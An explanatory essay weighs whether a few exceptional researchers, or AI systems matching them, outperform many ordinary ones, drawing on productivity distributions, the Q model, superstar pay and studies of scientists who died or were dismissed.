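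Machines help much more when they take over more kinds of task. If infinitely capable machines also took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, the speedup would be at most 4 times. If they took over 90 percent, it would be at most 225 times. Even infinitely capable machines would have to take over about half of the human tasks to produce a tenfold speedup. If machines took over 80 percent, being about ten times as productive as today's machines would be enough for a tenfold speedup.

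This counts against paying for a few extremely able AI researchers if they would be brilliant at only a minority of the work. Benjamin Jones supports his choice of σ with earlier work on hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found values of around 0.5 for the typical field. But that work measured differences between people, and AI might combine with other inputs differently. Jones also gives the example of economics, where computers do in a minute calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economic understanding has not improved nearly as much.

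Benjamin Jones's model is weaker evidence about rare ideas. In the model, people can do every task, so nothing is out of their reach, and intelligence affects only how much progress each dollar buys. The list of tasks is also fixed, so the model can't directly represent a better researcher who sees that half the planned experiments are unnecessary or finds a method that avoids the slowest step. Jones acknowledges that it handles creative search only in a simple way.

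### Sharp and gradual limits

Cunningham and Shetty's agents go from certain success, given enough time, to no chance at all as soon as an idea lies above their height. Agrawal and colleagues' routine workers also stop at a definite point. Ability might instead fade gradually. Let *h* now be the difficulty at which a researcher succeeds in half of all attempts, and let the chance of success at difficulty *z* be

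p = 1 / (1 + e^((z − h)/w))

The width *w* sets how gradually the chance falls. An idea 5 widths beyond *h* takes about 150 attempts on average, one 10 widths beyond takes about 22,000, and one 20 widths beyond takes about 485 million. In the apple model, agents alone would never find any of these ideas.

This one change turns the access claim into the cost claim. Ordinary researchers can now find every idea that was out of their reach if they make enough attempts, although the number needed soon becomes absurd. If attempts are independent, a thousand copies extend one copy's reach by about 7 widths, and a million copies extend it by about 14. Whether that helps depends on how far away the idea is compared with *w*. If *w* is tiny, even a million copies gain very little, and if it is zero, the sharp limit returns.

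The exact shape of the curve also matters. Under the formula above, if a stronger researcher's *h* is 5 widths higher, the number of attempts a weaker researcher needs to match one of the stronger one's levels off at about 150 as problems get harder. If the chance of success instead falls off like the tail of a bell curve, and the stronger researcher's limit is one SD higher, that number keeps rising. It is about 7 for problems 2 SDs beyond the weaker researcher's limit, about 110 at 5 SDs, and about 2,000 at 8 SDs. The two curves look much alike near *h*, where success is common enough to measure, but telling them apart far beyond it could take millions of attempts on a single problem.

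Evidence from AI agents could fit either a gradual limit or sharp limits on individual tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a smooth curve like the one above relates a model's chance of success to the time a task takes people. But a success rate of 50 percent might mean that the model has an even chance at every task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. In a July 2026 note on measuring ability, METR (2026) points out that a score can stand for either a share of tasks or a probability on one task. Repeated attempts would distinguish the two cases. After ten independent tries at each task, the first model would have solved 99.9 percent of them and the second 50 percent.

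*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham 2026) gives some support to the sharp version. It reports that agents can broadly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between. If agents' ability declined gradually as tasks got harder, one might expect many tasks that they could do only at great expense.

But a gradual limit would look almost the same if it were narrow. Suppose an agent's attempt costs a hundredth of what a person would charge for the task. By the formula above, agents are cheaper than the person up to about 4.6 widths beyond *h*, and by 9.2 widths they cost a hundred times as much. If *w* is small, few tasks fall between those points, and most people would give up on harder tasks long before an agent succeeded. Cunningham's observation therefore suggests that *w* is small for the agents of early 2026, but it can't show that *w* is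 zero.

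## How unequal researchers' output is, and why

Each of these models requires a figure for how much a strong researcher outperforms an ordinary one, and most of the figures so far have been assumptions. Data on human careers provide measured figures, if papers and citations are acceptable as rough measures of useful research.

Lotka (1926), in the classic study *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, took ten years of an index to the chemistry literature and counted the papers under every author whose name began with A or B. Of these 6,891 chemists, 58 percent had one paper. The number with *n* papers was roughly the number with one paper divided by *n*², a pattern now called Lotka's law.

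| Papers in ten years | Chemists counted | Predicted by dividing 3,991 by n² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,991 | 3,991 |
| 2 | 1,059 | 998 |
| 3 | 493 | 443 |
| 4 | 287 | 249 |
| 10 | 65 | 40 |
| 346 | 1 | 0.03 |

Chemists with ten or more papers were 7 percent of the list and were credited with about 46 percent of the papers. These totals overstate what some of them did alone, because Lotka credited every joint paper to its senior author. He thought Abderhalden, who had 346 papers, should perhaps be considered separately for that reason. Trivial papers alone don't explain the pattern. Lotka repeated the count with a short history of physics that listed only important contributions up to 1900, and 59 percent of its 1,325 names appeared once.

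A list like Lotka's mixes lifelong professors with students who published one paper and left. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) avoids this by following 2,887 physicists who published for at least twenty years. Their output is less unequal than in Lotka's list. A curve fitted to it has a median of about 37 papers and puts one physicist in twenty above about 94. Their citations are still very uneven. Only 5 percent ever wrote a paper that gathered 200 citations within ten years, and the bottom fifth never wrote one that gathered more than 20.

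### Small advantages that multiply

In 1957 William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, proposed an explanation for why a few researchers produce far more than the rest. As the ecologist Brian McGill recounts in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, Shockley had found this pattern in counts of papers and patents from Bell Laboratories and other research centres. He suggested that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles in a row to publish a paper: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal requires.

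Take an ordinary researcher who clears each hurdle half the time. She completes one project in 256, because 0.5⁸ is 1/256. A colleague who is 50 percent better at every hurdle clears each one three times in four and completes about one project in ten. The colleague's output is 1.5⁸ times as high, or about 26 times, although she has only a modest advantage at any one stage. When many varying factors multiply like this, the results tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which most values are low and a few are enormous. (The logarithms of the factors add up, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.)

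Because the advantages multiply, a single weakness can also cancel most of them. Someone 50 percent better at seven hurdles but only a tenth as good at the eighth produces just 1.7 times the ordinary output. A reader of McGill's essay pointed out that collaborators can cover for such gaps, which matters when choosing between better researchers and more of them. Eight people who are each 50 percent better at a different hurdle could, in principle, divide up a project and complete it as often as a star who is 50 percent better at all eight. So a gap of 26 to 1 between individuals may greatly exaggerate the gap between a star and a well-organised group. The size of the exaggeration depends on which skills people can hand over. It is easy to pass a draft to a better writer, but someone who hasn't followed the work may not recognise a worthwhile result in it.

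### Success that breeds success

A rival explanation, cumulative advantage, does not require researchers to differ in ability. An early success brings a researcher grants, students, a better post and closer attention to her later work, and these make further success more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about more being given to those who already have.

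Two equally able researchers who start with one paper each can show how strong the effect might be. Each new paper goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the number that researcher already has. After many papers, every possible split between them is equally likely. In one pair out of five, one researcher therefore ends up with at least nine times as many papers as the other, purely because of who got ahead early.

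In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, Derek de Solla Price showed that cumulative advantage alone can produce Lotka's inverse-square pattern, so the skew doesn't prove that talent is unequal. Lotka himself had warned in 1926 that the shape of such a curve reveals little about its cause.

Measuring the likely causes directly has not settled the matter either. Schwartz, in *Research Productivity and Publication Output*, argues that intellectual traits, education, institutional support and available time do not help explain why some scholars publish more than others. This is a problem for both explanations, since institutional support is one of the main ways an early advantage is supposed to grow. It may be less of a problem for Shockley's. If eight independent skills vary equally and multiply, each accounts for only an eighth of the variance in output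 on a logarithmic scale, so a study that measured one or two of them would explain little.

### Separating luck from skill

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed an equal-odds rule: a scientist's number of hits rises in proportion to her total output, so each paper has about the same chance of being a hit, wherever it falls in her career. If that chance were also the same for every scientist, great scientists would differ from ordinary ones only in making more attempts, and a large enough group of ordinary scientists could make as many.

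Within a single career, the evidence agrees with Simonton. Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won his Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won his for work he did after Yale forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper in the first twenty years of their career, but only because that is when they publish the most papers. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citations among each person's papers, the timing of the most-cited ones looked the same.

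Between careers, the rule fails. Sinatra and colleagues built a model in which everyone's papers draw their citations from the same distribution and people differ only in how many they write. It gave the wrong relation between a physicist's total output and the success of her best paper. It also couldn't explain why the physicists with the most successful papers had usually done well with their other papers too. A second model fitted far better:

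citations = Q · p

In the model, *p* is a project's potential, drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone. Each scientist has a fixed *Q*, which multiplies *p*. Three physicists who had each written about a hundred papers had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

Luck matters more than *Q* for any one paper. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of *p* is 0.93 and that of *Q* is 0.21, so differences between scientists account for only about 18 percent of the variation in a single paper's citations. Over thirty papers the luck mostly averages out, and *Q* accounts for about 87 percent of the variation in their average. A long record is therefore strong evidence that something about a scientist or her circumstances differs, while one great paper is only weak evidence of this.

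The model can also be used to estimate how many more papers a researcher with a lower *Q* would need to match one with a higher *Q*. According to Sinatra and colleagues, a physicist with a *Q* of 10 can expect about 250 citations for the best of a hundred papers, while one with a *Q* of 1.2 can expect about 30. Roughly one in 120 of the stronger physicist's papers reaches 250 citations. If the fitted curve holds that far out, about one in 430,000 of the weaker physicist's papers does, so matching the stronger physicist would take about 3,700 times as many papers. This is a stark example of the claim that weaker researchers need many more attempts to reach the same result. It doesn't support the claim that some results are beyond them, because *p* has no upper limit in the model and anyone who kept trying would eventually draw a large enough one.

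*Q* is not the same as talent. Northeastern University's *New study* quotes Sinatra as saying that it "is not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and reflects how other scientists perceive someone's output, which may depend on institution, location or gender. *Q* would also include research taste. The model assumes that everyone draws projects from the same distribution, so a physicist who regularly chose better projects would appear to have a higher *Q*.

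For 95 percent of the 823 physicists with at least fifty papers, early and late values of *Q* differed by no more than chance would produce. The Matthew effect would probably make *Q* rise as a scientist becomes famous, so a steadily growing reputation is a poor explanation of *Q*. A lasting advantage from the start, such as a doctorate from a famous department, would still look exactly like talent. Cumulative advantage may do more to explain the number of papers, since yearly output nearly tripled over a career among the physicists with the most successful papers. The sample leaves out everyone who quit early, so it can't show how many people with a high *Q* never got started.

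### Whose work the advances rest on

Even if a few scientists produce most of the influential papers, they may depend on everybody else. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (quoted in English in The Spectator, 1972). Sociologists call this the Ortega hypothesis. The opposing Newton hypothesis, named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that major advances build mainly on earlier major advances.

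In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's idea by looking at whom physicists cite. They concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work that later discoveries build on, and that even minor papers draw disproportionately on eminent scientists. *The Spectator* said they had demolished Ortega's idea.

*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) reports a much larger test, covering about 870,000 papers published in 2003 and their nearly ten million references. It ranked both the papers and the works they cited by how often each was later cited. In all four broad fields, the most successful papers cited the top 1 percent of earlier papers more than other papers did, and cited middling work less. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in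 the physical and social sciences. If Ortega were right, the most successful papers should have cited middling work about as often as other papers did.

Researchers may cite famous papers out of habit, so Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how often they would be cited. The results barely changed, which suggests that habit doesn't explain them. But the popularity of some topics still might, because papers on a popular topic tend to cite one another and collect many citations. That would produce the same pattern even if no exceptional researchers were involved.

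Citations also miss much of the work Ortega had in mind, such as that of the technician who got the apparatus working or the student who showed that a promising route was a dead end. References don't always reflect influence, either. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced errors that had spread from paper to paper in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis itself, which is evidence that some authors cited works they hadn't examined.

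Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that a notable share of the work cited in top papers was middling, and that nobody knows whether the advances would have happened without it. The evidence for the Newton hypothesis has the same gap, because if one researcher hadn't written a paper that everyone builds on, somebody else might have written it a year later. Studies of fields whose leading scientists died or lost their posts come closer to testing whether others would have done the same work.

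### People who do it twice

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argues that a few discoveries per decade drive most of the progress in biology, and that their rate could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented researchers. One of his reasons is that a tiny number of people make these discoveries, "often the same people repeatedly", which suggests skill rather than random search.

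Lotka's 6,891 chemists provide a rough check on this argument. If fifty great discoveries were distributed among them at random, the expected number of pairs of discoveries by the same person would be only 0.18. If each paper were equally likely to contain one, prolific chemists would have more chances, and the expected number would rise to about 1.1. A dozen repeat discoverers would therefore be very hard to explain by luck, even after allowing for how much some people publish, so Amodei has good reason to reject random search.

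Skill may not be the only alternative explanation. The calculation treats a second discovery as independent of the first, but someone who makes a great discovery usually gets a larger laboratory and better students, and may also get the credit for what those students find. The most convincing cases for Amodei's view would be people who made a second discovery before the first brought them any reward, or in a new field with few resources.

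Repeated discoveries by the same person also don't distinguish between the three claims about better researchers. A biologist who makes four great discoveries in a career may work at fifty times the usual rate, in which case fifty ordinary colleagues would together make as many. Amodei's other reason is that researchers could often have made these discoveries years earlier. He gives the example of CRISPR, a natural system that biologists eventually turned into a gene-editing tool. The delay could mean that finding this use was beyond most of the people who knew about the system, or only that few of them were looking for one.

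### What a hundredfold salary measures

Shockley also set salaries, and he noticed that pay varied much less than output. The best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50 to 100 percent more than the average while producing ten times as much, so it made sense for a manager to hire the best researchers and pay them the higher salaries. AI companies now pay much larger premiums for top researchers. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay ranging from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for the most sought-after people at the leading laboratories.

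Epoch AI argues that a hundredfold gap in pay need not mean a hundredfold gap in quality. It uses a theory from the economist Sherwin Rosen, who explained how small differences in ability can produce huge differences in earnings. For this to happen, one person's work must reach a very large market, and buyers must be unable to make up for lower quality with greater quantity. At the 2012 Olympics, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres by 0.12 seconds and got nearly all the attention, and no team of slightly slower sprinters could have taken his place.

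A hypothetical laboratory earns $20 billion a year and can fill only one research post. One candidate would raise its revenue by 1 percent, or $200 million, and another by 0.9 percent, or $180 million. The laboratory should be willing to pay the first candidate up to $20 million more than the second. If the second would accept $200,000, and rival laboratories bid the first candidate's pay up to that limit, she earns about a hundred times as much for adding 11 percent more revenue.

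Epoch AI notes that the race between laboratories, the trade secrets senior researchers know, and the management work many of them do also raise top salaries. It adds that the laboratories could be wrong about how much quality matters. These factors make the wage-based headcount that Bloom and colleagues used less reliable, because it would count a star paid a hundred times the usual salary as a hundred researchers even if she were only 11 percent better.

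Under Rosen's second condition, however, no laboratory would pay a star $30 million if several cheaper researchers could do her job. Such pay therefore suggests that the laboratories don't believe they can replace quality with numbers, at least not quickly and with limited computing power for experiments. But pay isn't a measure of how large the difference in quality is, and Epoch AI explains why the size matters for automated research. If top researchers are a hundred times as good, AI systems that match them would speed up progress far more than systems that match the average. But if most of the pay gap is a superstar effect, the extra gain could be much smaller.

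## What happened when top scientists died or were dismissed

AI laboratories pay their top researchers as if nobody cheaper could do the same job. One way to test that belief is to see whether anybody else does the work when a top scientist is gone. Economists have studied what happened after eminent scientists died in mid-career, and after the Nazi government forced many of Germany's best scientists out of their universities in 1933.

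Losing a top scientist tests whether others could have done her work only if the loss has nothing to do with the state of the science. If she leaves a field because it has run out of good problems, its output would have fallen anyway. A sudden death avoids this problem. Output should dip and then recover if other researchers can take over her work, but the drop should last if they can't.

The result can still be hard to interpret, because a star's death may change three things at once. Her own work stops, others no longer get ideas and training from her, and she no longer influences who works in the field and how. Losing her work and her help should lower the field's output, but losing her influence might raise it if she had been keeping good people out. The field could therefore publish as much as before and still lack the discoveries she would have made.

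### Coauthors

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied researchers who had written papers with 112 American life scientists. These scientists all died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. They were among 10,349 elite scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, identified by large grants, many citations or patents, major prizes or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The dead scientists' coauthors included 5,267 faculty members at American medical schools. Azoulay and colleagues matched nearly all of these faculty members to someone at a similar career stage, with a similar publication record, whose own star collaborator was still alive.

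Azoulay and colleagues weighted each paper by how often other researchers cited its journal, to allow for quality. After a star scientist died, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2 percent compared with that of matched scientists. Part of the drop was papers they would have written with the star, but their output without the star also fell, by about 5 percent. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output showed no sign of a later recovery.

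Interrupted projects can't explain much of this loss. On average, the coauthors had last published with the star nine years before the death, and those who had done so recently lost only slightly more. Losing a powerful friend doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. Coauthors didn't lose significantly more if the star had trained them, controlled an especially large research budget, or sat on the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

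The quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17 percent of their output, while the rest lost 6 or 7 percent. Working at the same institution made no significant difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost "an irreplaceable source of ideas", though they admit they couldn't test every kind of patronage, such as a star's influence with journal editors.

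The average star had 47 of these coauthors. If each lost 5 percent of the output they produced without the star, then by a rough calculation science lost the star's own work plus what two or three of these coauthors would normally have produced. That is a large loss, but it is consistent with a model in which researchers are interchangeable, if a star counts as several people.

The finding therefore fits the claim that smarter researchers reach ideas faster, but gives little support to the claim that they reach ideas others cannot. Even if the coauthors could not replace a star's ideas, other scientists may have been able to. A coauthor who has spent twenty years on the star's topics may find it hard to change direction, while scientists who never worked with the star publish the ideas the star would have supplied.

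The size of the decline also depends on which deaths are included. A 2007 draft of the study covered 137 stars and estimated a decline of 8 to 18 percent. A December 2008 draft covered 161 and estimated 5 to 10 percent, and the final range for the 112 sudden deaths was 5 to 8 percent. When Azoulay and colleagues gave the comparison group made-up dates of death, they found no decline.

### Outsiders

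Two of the same economists then looked at researchers who had never worked with the star. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after a long illness. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die.

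The researchers needed to define fields in a way that didn't depend on who knew whom. They took each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used software to find articles with similar content, whoever wrote them. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had published a study in 1998 of how yeast forms spores. The software found 72 related articles, which together counted as one small subfield. The researchers built comparison subfields in the same way from papers by living stars of similar age, matched by journal, year, and approximate numbers of authors and citations. One of the comparison subfields for Herskowitz started from a study of hepatitis C. In all, they compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that hadn't.

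The number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators wrote only about 11 percent of the papers to begin with, so a subfield with 100 papers would have lost about two of theirs and gained between seven and eight from other people. The total rose by an estimated 5.2 percent, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

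The extra papers were not routine work. The table groups papers by how often they were eventually cited, and shows how the output of people who had never collaborated with the star changed in each group.

| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
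| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

Chance could easily account for the small changes in the first three rows, but not for the changes in the other rows. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but brought in newer ideas from elsewhere. The increase occurred only in papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work.

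Outsiders produced more highly cited papers after a star died, which they could hardly have done if only the star had been capable of the field's best work. This counts against the strongest form of the belief that some scientists are irreplaceable. It also suggests that a star's control can hide what others can do. Outsiders' output rose by about 13 percent where the dead star had an above-average citation record, but by only about 4 percent where the record was below average.

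Few of these stars had formal power over their rivals. Just three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH grant panel, and another three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't consider it worth challenging such a prominent figure. After a star's death, former collaborators could sometimes still keep outsiders away. Outsiders' work grew less where those collaborators held more of the field's funding, though the evidence for this is less firm.

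But the table leaves out the star's own papers from before and after the death, so it can show that other people did more, but not that they made up for what the star would have done. The outsiders' total output didn't rise, because they wrote these papers in place of papers in other fields. The subfields that grew most were those in which the star had been losing momentum, so the comparison is with the end of the star's career, not its best years.

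In the working paper, the economists concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they more cautiously called the implications for society ambiguous, since a gatekeeper may help a young field build up shared methods. "We are NOT saying that stars are bad for science," Graff Zivin told Inverse in *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*.

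### Germany after 1933

The Nazi dismissals removed many more scientists at once. A 1933 law expelled from public employment anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent and anyone the government considered politically unreliable. Between 13 and 18 percent of the researchers covered lost their university posts within two years, according to a Japanese review of the research (Onozuka, 2012). The dismissed researchers had better records than average, and several had won Nobel Prizes. Some departments lost more than half their scientists, while others at the same university lost none.

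The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences between departments in several studies. For *Peer effects in science* (2012), he collected data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared scientists who kept their posts in departments that lost many people with those in departments that lost few or none. He found no effect on the output of those who stayed, even when the colleagues they lost were among the very best.

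By contrast, losing one coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, according to the 2009 working paper version of the same study. This agrees with the American evidence, in which coauthors' output fell most if they shared the star's topics, but fell no more than others' if they shared the star's workplace.

Doctoral students did depend on the quality of their professors. Waldinger (2010) studied people who took doctorates in mathematics between 1925 and 1938. Having professors who were one standard deviation better, measured by citations, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history*, the students of highly cited professors suffered most,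 and the fall in the number of professors could not explain the damage.

Waldinger's explanation, in an earlier summary of *Peer Effects in Science*, is that established professors have contacts elsewhere, while students don't yet have a professional network outside their own university. The result also matters for the access claim, because if good teachers can turn some students into much better researchers, then part of what separates exceptional researchers from ordinary ones can be learned. A group might then, with better training, reach an idea that it cannot reach today. But a thousand ordinary supervisors may not be able to provide that training.

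*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings to Allied bombs. In the short run, losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced it by 0.05. According to Waldinger's 2012 draft, the bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data ended.

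This is consistent with Waldinger's finding that colleagues had no effect on one another, because a department can lose a star's own papers while everyone who remains works as well as before. He also found that stars had attracted other successful scientists, so a department that lost them went on to hire weaker people. The damage could last long after the dismissed scientists would have retired.

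The gap of nearly fifty years is the most striking result in any of these studies, but it doesn't show that nobody could replace the scientists who left. Most of them emigrated, and many continued their research abroad, so science as a whole did not lose them. Equally good scientists existed elsewhere, but the German departments failed to attract them because hiring them was too expensive for a department with a limited budget and a damaged reputation. This resembles the cost claim, although the difficulty was in hiring better researchers, not in finding enough ordinary ones.

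Buildings may matter more today. In a summary for an LSE blog, Waldinger points out that science now relies far more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to have an advantage in fields that depend on such equipment, because outsiders need access to it. They also leave open whether their results apply to industrial research. In an AI laboratory, for example, someone with a better idea still needs enough chips to test it.

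### When stars arrive

In 2012 George Borjas and Kirk Doran published a study of what happened when exceptional researchers arrived rather than left. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. They knew some subjects much better than their new colleagues did. If exceptional researchers mostly help the people around them, American mathematicians in those subjects should have benefited.

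The Americans whose research overlapped most with that of the Soviet mathematicians published less than before and were less likely to write an outstanding paper. More of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of American mathematics had grown much.

Competition is a likely reason for the Americans' losses. A country has a limited number of posts for mathematicians, and leading journals have limited space. If an excellent newcomer takes a post, someone else can't have it, however useful the newcomer's ideas are. The losses therefore don't mean that the Americans had nothing to learn from the newcomers.

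Paper counts are a poor guide to whether a researcher is replaceable. If posts and grants largely determine how many papers a field publishes, the total will stay about the same when a star arrives or dies. American mathematics could have gained profound theorems, and a field of biology could have lost a profound discovery, with little change in the number of papers either field published.

### Ideas that never appear in the count

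Even without limits on posts and grants, the loss of one great idea would barely show in these data. Suppose a field would have published 1,000 papers over ten years, including one great discovery by its star. Without her, it would publish 999, a fall of 0.1 percent. The standard error of the 2019 study's estimate for total output was about 3 percent, thirty times as large.

Citations don't solve the problem, because papers that were never written can't be cited. Also, when outsiders take a field in a new direction, later researchers cite the papers that started it, and no one can say how many citations the star's abandoned direction would have received.

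These studies also don't compare stars with ordinary researchers. The 452 scientists in the 2019 study came from an elite of 12,935, and only about sixteen of them died per year on average. A field that lost one could still draw on thousands of people with comparable records, and on younger researchers who were about to match them. Graff Zivin expects some of the newcomers to become stars. The evidence that outsiders can take over a star's field may therefore show only that one exceptional researcher can replace another.

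A proper test of whether smarter researchers reach ideas that many ordinary ones cannot would require a field to lose all its exceptional researchers and get no help from any elsewhere. Even in the German departments that lost half their scientists, those who remained could still read work published by the best physicists and chemists abroad. All the comparisons here are also limited to the range of human intelligence.

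A less drastic test would follow particular problems. When a star dies, researchers could use her grant applications, notebooks and students to list the questions she was trying to answer, before anyone knew the outcome. They could then record who solved each one, how long it took, and what the solvers' earlier records were like. If people with ordinary records solved most of the questions within a few years, the speed claim would look strong. If exceptional people solved nearly all of them, the results would suggest that quality is hard to replace. Questions that remained open after thirty years would be ambiguous, because the star might not have solved them either.

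## Whether more ability still pays at the very top

If extra ability stops helping above some level, a company gains little by paying for AI researchers above that level, and the thousand competent copies look like the better purchase. Studies of scientists who died or were dismissed start with people who had already succeeded. Another approach is to measure ability first, preferably in childhood, and see what those people achieved decades later.

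According to the threshold hypothesis, extra ability stops helping, or nearly stops, above a certain level. In one version, scores on creativity tests rise with IQ only up to about 120, a score that about 9 percent of people exceed. In the other, real achievements such as patents and discoveries stop rising with ability. The first version could be true and the second false, because a discovery requires much more than a creativity test measures.

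### Creativity tests and an IQ of 120

Psychologists usually trace the first version to J. P. Guilford, who studied divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. A typical test gives people a few minutes to list unusual uses for a common object. But Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* that Guilford made a different claim, that a high IQ was almost necessary for high scores on such tests but did not guarantee them.

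On a graph with IQ along the bottom and creativity up the side, Guilford's claim predicts a triangle, with low-IQ people all scoring low on creativity and high-IQ people scoring anywhere from low to high. A threshold predicts a line that climbs and then flattens. Guilford and a colleague found triangles in 20 of 25 plots for one family of tests, but no bend in the line, and concluded that there was no threshold. In *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016) also found the triangle consistently, across eight studies totalling 12,255 people, and called the evidence for a threshold mixed.

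Much of the support for a threshold comes from studies that estimate its location from the data. Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, tested 297 people and found a threshold at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas. For originality, the threshold was about 100 by a lenient standard and about 120 by a demanding one. They found no threshold for self-reported creative achievements. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, studied 568 Chinese children and found a threshold at an IQ of 109 for the number and variety of ideas and 117 for their originality.

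A threshold that moves this much may come partly from the method. The oldest method splits a sample at an IQ of 120 and compares the correlation between IQ and creativity on either side. People above 120 differ less from one another in IQ than people below it, and this alone weakens the correlation. If IQ and creativity follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation is about 0.44 below 120 and only 0.23 above it. Weiss and colleagues analyzed two samples of about 450 people each without splitting them, found no threshold in either, and recommended abandoning the threshold idea.

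In the largest recent test, *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026) counted how many uses 9,358 students in a Hong Kong enrichment programme could each think of for an object. The relationship between IQ and the number of ideas had no significant bend at 120. The best-fitting bend was at 102. Ten more IQ points brought one extra idea below that point and about 0.3 of one above it, so extra intelligence still helped, but less. A model with no bend fitted almost as well.

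Even a clear bend in the relationship between intelligence and creativity test scores would be weak evidence about research, because the tests score people on having ideas, not on finding out which ones work. *The Road to Creative Achievement* describes a reanalysis in which both creativity scores and intelligence predicted people's achievements up to twenty years later. Creativity scores were the stronger predictor, but adding intelligence improved the prediction.

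### Differences within the top 1 percent

The second version of the hypothesis is harder to test, because ordinary tests measure very high ability badly. Most of their questions separate average people from one another, and few are hard enough to separate the able from the exceptionally able, so both groups score near the maximum. Test makers also can't easily work out what a very high score means. Only about one person in 32,000 should have an IQ above 160, so a sample of 2,000 people used to set the scale will probably contain nobody in that range.

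Small test errors also matter more when the people tested have similar ability. If IQ follows a bell curve, the IQs of people in the top 1 percent have a standard deviation of only about 5 points. If the test's errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points, about half the variation in this group's scores is noise. A study could then find little relation between scores and achievement even if ability mattered a great deal.

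The psychologist Julian Stanley got around this problem in 1971, when he began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in the United States. He took children of 12 or 13 who had scored in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school test and gave them the SAT, a college entrance exam for students four or five years older. Their scores varied as much as those of ordinary high-school students. A score of 500 out of 800 on the mathematics section put a child in the top 1 in 200, and 700 put a child in the top 1 in 10,000.

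*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reported that by their early thirties, 30 percent of the children who had scored at least 500 in mathematics or verbal reasoning had earned a doctorate, including law and medical degrees. Among those who had scored at least 700, 50 percent had earned one, compared with about 1 percent of Americans in general. The higher scorers also had more patents, higher incomes and more posts at leading universities.

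*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), a later review, divided over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent, into quarters by their scores at 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter had done much better than the bottom quarter on doctorates, publications, patents and high incomes. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold above which more ability stops helping. They attribute the apparent thresholds in earlier studies to tests with low ceilings, small samples, achievements that were too common, or follow-ups that were too short.

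*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared people with the same level of degree to test whether higher scorers succeed only because they earn better degrees. Among 1,586 participants, the share with a patent or scientific publication rose with the early mathematics score within each group, whether the highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate.

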